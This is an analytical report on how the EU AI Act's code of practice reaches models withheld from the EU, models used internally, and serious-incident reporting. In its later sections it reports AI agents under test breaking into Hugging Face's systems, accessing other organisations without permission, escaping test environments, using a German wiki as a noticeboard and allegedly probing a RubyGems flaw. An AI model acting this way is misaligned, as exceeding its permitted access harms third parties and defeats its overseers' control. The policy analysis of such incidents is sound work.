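Most of the code's commitments take effect when a signatory places a model on the EU market, which may never happen if the provider sells the model only outside the EU or uses it only inside the company. A provider that tests such a model and publishes its safety documents anyway is probably doing more than EU law requires, so these cases are useful evidence of whether signatories apply the code worldwide.

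### Models that providers keep out of the EU

#### Meta's licence terms

Meta's exclusion of EU users is the best known. When it released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, it refused a licence for the versions that can process images to anyone living in the EU and to any company with its main place of business there. It did the same with Llama 4 in April 2025. All the Llama 4 models can process images, so developers in the EU could not use any of them.

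Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it would hold back such models because European regulation was unpredictable. Axios reported that the problem was complying with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, when training on Europeans' data, and not the AI Act. The code cannot have been the reason either, since both exclusions came before it and Meta never signed it.

Meta makes an exception for people who use a product that contains Llama 4. An American company can therefore build the model into an app and sell it in Portugal. Under the Commission's guidelines, Meta has probably placed Llama 4 on the EU market once someone sells such an app there, because Meta has not clearly ruled out use in the EU. Because Llama 4 came out before August 2025, Meta would have until August 2027 to comply.

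The exclusion did not affect Meta's safety documents. The company published one model card for each release, describing its tests for risks such as help with chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Anyone could read the card, including developers in the EU who had no right to use the model. A signatory that published the same information about a model it withheld from the EU would be going beyond its commitments under the code.

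#### Limited access to signatories' models

Signatories also delayed European launches before the code existed. OpenAI released its video generator, Sora, in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU in late February 2025. It published Sora's system card at the US launch, so Europeans could read the safety information more than two months before they could use the product. If a signatory now waited until the EU launch to publish a system card, that would be worse than OpenAI's earlier practice, and the code's deadlines could be the reason.

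No large signatory seems to have publicly named the AI Act in 2026 as its reason for keeping a flagship model out of the EU while selling it elsewhere. The clearest interruption of European access resulted from a US government order. China Daily (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had suspended two of its most powerful models after the US Department of Commerce ordered it to do so on national security grounds. Users outside Europe also lost access. The Commission said it was assessing the practical impact on European users, which suggests that it had not asked for the suspension.

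A suspension after launch also differs from an exclusion at launch because the signatory should normally have given the AI Office a Model Report before the suspension. The information Anthropic gave the AI Office about the two models is not public.

Anthropic's Mythos model raises the separate problem of access for regulators. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reported on 23 July that Anthropic had let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, analyse Mythos, while the Commission was still negotiating the terms of its own tests. The Commission wanted to protect essential infrastructure and keep the company from learning sensitive information. The delay therefore came at least partly from the Commission's side, and it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic treats European customers differently.

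By contrast, OpenAI says it has worked with EU and national agencies, companies and operators of critical infrastructure to equip them with its most advanced cybersecurity models, under a plan it launched in May 2026. It limits access to vetted organisations, and Europe has its own programme. A power company in Brazil may find it harder to get the same models, but that would be because of OpenAI's choice of partners, not a commitment under the code, which has no rules on whom signatories must sell to.

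#### Features that arrive late

A provider may also launch a model in the EU but hold back a feature, such as a tool that lets the model act on websites. The commitments still apply in full to the underlying model, because it is on the EU market. The withheld feature can also trigger an update to the Model Report, which Measure 7.6 requires when new tools or other changes materially undermine a signatory's reasons for accepting the model's risks.

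When a signatory has to update its report depends on where it offers the new feature. If it deliberately changes a model and offers the change on the EU market, it has to finish the new risk assessment and the updated report first. If it offers the feature only in Brazil, it has to update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning that an update is necessary. It could therefore let Brazilian customers use the feature before finishing the assessment and still comply with the wording of Measure 7.6, though perhaps not with the broad reading of Measure 4.2.

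A researcher could check for this by comparing the dates of the feature's launch outside the EU, its launch in the EU, and any update to the public system card. If updates regularly followed the first launch anywhere, the signatory would be treating customers inside and outside the EU alike. Updates that regularly followed the EU launch instead would be good evidence of EU-only practice.

### Models used only inside the company

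#### Recital 97

AI companies often use their newest models internally before selling them, for example to write software or run experiments. Recital 97 of the AI Act is the main text on whether the duties for models apply to such use. Under the recital, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and people's rights are not affected.

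The exemption applies only if all of these conditions hold. A company that used an unreleased model only to summarise its own meeting notes would probably be exempt. It would probably not be exempt if it used the model to check customers' requests for misuse, because its service would depend on that check. Nor would it be exempt if it used the model to choose between job applicants, because this affects their rights.

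Software development is the hardest common case. Suppose an unreleased model writes much of the code for a chatbot that the company sells in Europe. The chatbot might not exist in its current form without the model, but customers never interact with the model, and engineers could have written the code without it, though more slowly. It is therefore debatable whether the model is "essential" to the service. This question will matter more as AI companies use their own models for more of their work.

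The guidelines treat internal use that fails the recital's conditions as placing the model on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, concludes that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope just because they keep it in-house. But neither the guidelines nor the recital can override Article 2, which excludes testing before a model is on the market.

It is also unclear how far the exclusion for testing extends. According to MLex (2026), the Commission said in September that internal use, including the testing done by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies enough legal certainty. Companies cannot plan around a case-by-case test, but the Commission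 may have good reasons to learn more about the incidents before taking a position.

#### What the code adds

The code is clearer than the Act about work before release. Signatories recognise that they should assess and reduce systemic risks along "the entire model lifecycle", including development before a model is on the market. They can tie the lighter tests before launch to training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access, among other things. For example, a signatory could test a model before allowing all its employees to use it.

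These commitments are easiest to apply to a model that the signatory intends to release, which leaves a gap. A company that decided never to sell a model in the EU could argue that the commitments did not cover it, because the model's lifecycle had never led to an EU launch. The principle of interpreting the chapter by its purpose counts against that argument, since a model can cause systemic harm without being for sale.

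The code also covers unreleased models indirectly, through its rules for models already on the market. A signatory may have to update the Model Report for a released model after a serious incident or near miss involving "a similar model". An unreleased successor developed with similar methods could well be similar enough, so a signatory that learned of a dangerous failure in testing could then have to reconsider a model that customers in Europe were already using. Any safeguards it added to the model itself would also protect customers outside Europe.

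If a signatory's safety report covers internal use, that is weak evidence that the company is applying the code, because California's SB 53 also requires the largest developers to report on internal use.

### Serious incidents under Commitment 9

Commitment 9 of the code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities in the EU. The deadlines depend on the harm, whereas Article 55 of the Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires reports only "without undue delay".

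| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

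The deadlines run from when the signatory knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. A company that discovers in July that its model attacked someone in April still has five days from the discovery. Signatories also have to look for incidents, for instance in media reports, research papers and social media posts, so a company cannot avoid the deadlines by failing to check.

The first report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It must also say what the signatory is doing in response and what it recommends that the authorities do. The root cause analysis can come later. The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and must submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

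The reporting deadlines contain no condition about where the harm occurs. If a signatory's model helped to permanently disable part of Brazil's power grid, the deadlines, read literally, would require a report to the AI Office within two days. On the narrow reading of the chapter, the signatory could reply that the harm had no significant effect on the EU market. The literal reading seems better, because the reports are meant to inform risk assessment and the same attack could happen in Portugal. But the report would go only to European authorities, so Brazil's government would have to learn of the model's role from the company, the press or the AI Office.

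The code also seems to cover more incidents than the Act, which defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and does not list cybersecurity breaches as a category. Signatories should probably report serious breaches even when the damage is small. A signatory could argue that a breach without serious harm is not a serious incident, since the Act's definitions prevail when the two conflict. But the code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches would then add little, because most breaches that qualified would already fall into another category.

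### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

#### What is public

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 23 July that the Commission had received a notification from OpenAI. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official as saying that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. In Anthropic's case, its models had accessed three other organisations without permission during tests.

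If the official was right, OpenAI must have told the Commission by 21 July, when it announced its role. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion five days earlier, on 16 July, without knowing which model was behind it. Unless OpenAI knew before that disclosure that its models were involved, it met the code's five-day deadline for contacting the AI Office.

Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has published the notification, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contained everything the code requires in a first report. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it thought it was legally obliged to notify the AI Office. The notification came before the Commission could impose fines, so OpenAI could have regarded it as a courtesy.

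#### The argument that it had to report

The strongest reason to think OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident is that one of the models involved was already on the EU market. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that the incident involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, a comment from DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, argues that OpenAI had to report serious incidents because GPT-5.6 Sol was already released in Europe.

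The wording of the code supports this. Signatories commit to reporting any breach to which their model contributed "directly or indirectly", and the commitment covers the model's whole lifecycle, with no exception for tests carried out after release. An attack on another company's systems clearly counts as a cyberattack. The only real doubt under the code is whether the breach was "serious", since the damage appears to have been limited.

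Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

#### The argument that it did not

The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties in Article 55 apply once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI attributed the breach mainly to an internal research model it had never released. Article 2's exclusion for testing also seems to apply, because the models were being evaluated when they got out.

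That exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but this exception may not help the Commission. The Act uses the phrase for deliberately testing an AI system outside the laboratory to collect data, whereas OpenAI meant to keep its test isolated.

Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that a Commission official told Euronews the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. This would be a sensible rule, since a company's duty to the victims of an accident should not be weaker because its product was unfinished. But the rule is hard to find in the Act, since a company whose model breaks into a server has not supplied the model to anyone. The official may be treating the internal use itself as market placement, under the conditions in recital 97. An attack that exposed people's personal data could meet those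 conditions, because it would affect their rights.

OpenAI probably had to report the breach because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, and this obligation was clearer under the code than under the Act. If only the unreleased model had been involved, it would be much less certain that OpenAI had to report it. Companies tend to test their most capable models before release, so their legal obligations are least clear for the models that could cause the most dangerous incidents.

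#### The Commission's inquiry

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office has since found the documents both companies provided voluntarily insufficient and sent formal requests for more, part of a wider set that began in August. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, held a special meeting on models that escape control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the inquiry raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

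No finding or fine was public by late October. A decision that the Act applied would matter to customers outside the EU, because companies would have to secure tests in any country if an escaped model could reach Europe. If the Commission decided that the Act did not apply, signatories would still have the code's commitments on sandboxes and security, but the AI Office would have weaker grounds for enforcing them before release.

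### Two incidents with less clear reporting

Between May and July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a noticeboard. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Two days later, ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) quoted Regnier as saying that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, though he declined to say when.

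Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI had not reported the German case. Regnier did not name the incident in the sentence ABC Color quotes, so he may have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face. Euractiv may also have relied on older information. Public evidence does not show which version is correct.

The Next Web cites a Reuters finding that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything publicly. If OpenAI reported it only after the news broke, the report would have missed the five-day deadline. That deadline may not have applied, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm.

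The other incident involved RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software. Researchers alleged that OpenAI agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case but that OpenAI had not filed an official report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. Under the code, a company that cannot confirm an attack must still file a report if it suspects one with reasonable likelihood.

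Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, and severity explains which incidents it reports better than the victim's location does. Location could explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, since an American non-profit runs RubyGems. But OpenAI did report the Hugging Face incident, and that company has its headquarters in New York, although it also has an office in Paris and many European users.

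In mid-September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster, which could make its reporting more consistent. The code may have contributed, but OpenAI was also responding to researchers and journalists who had found incidents before the company disclosed them. A good test would be to compare how promptly it publishes future incidents that harm people in Europe and those that don't.
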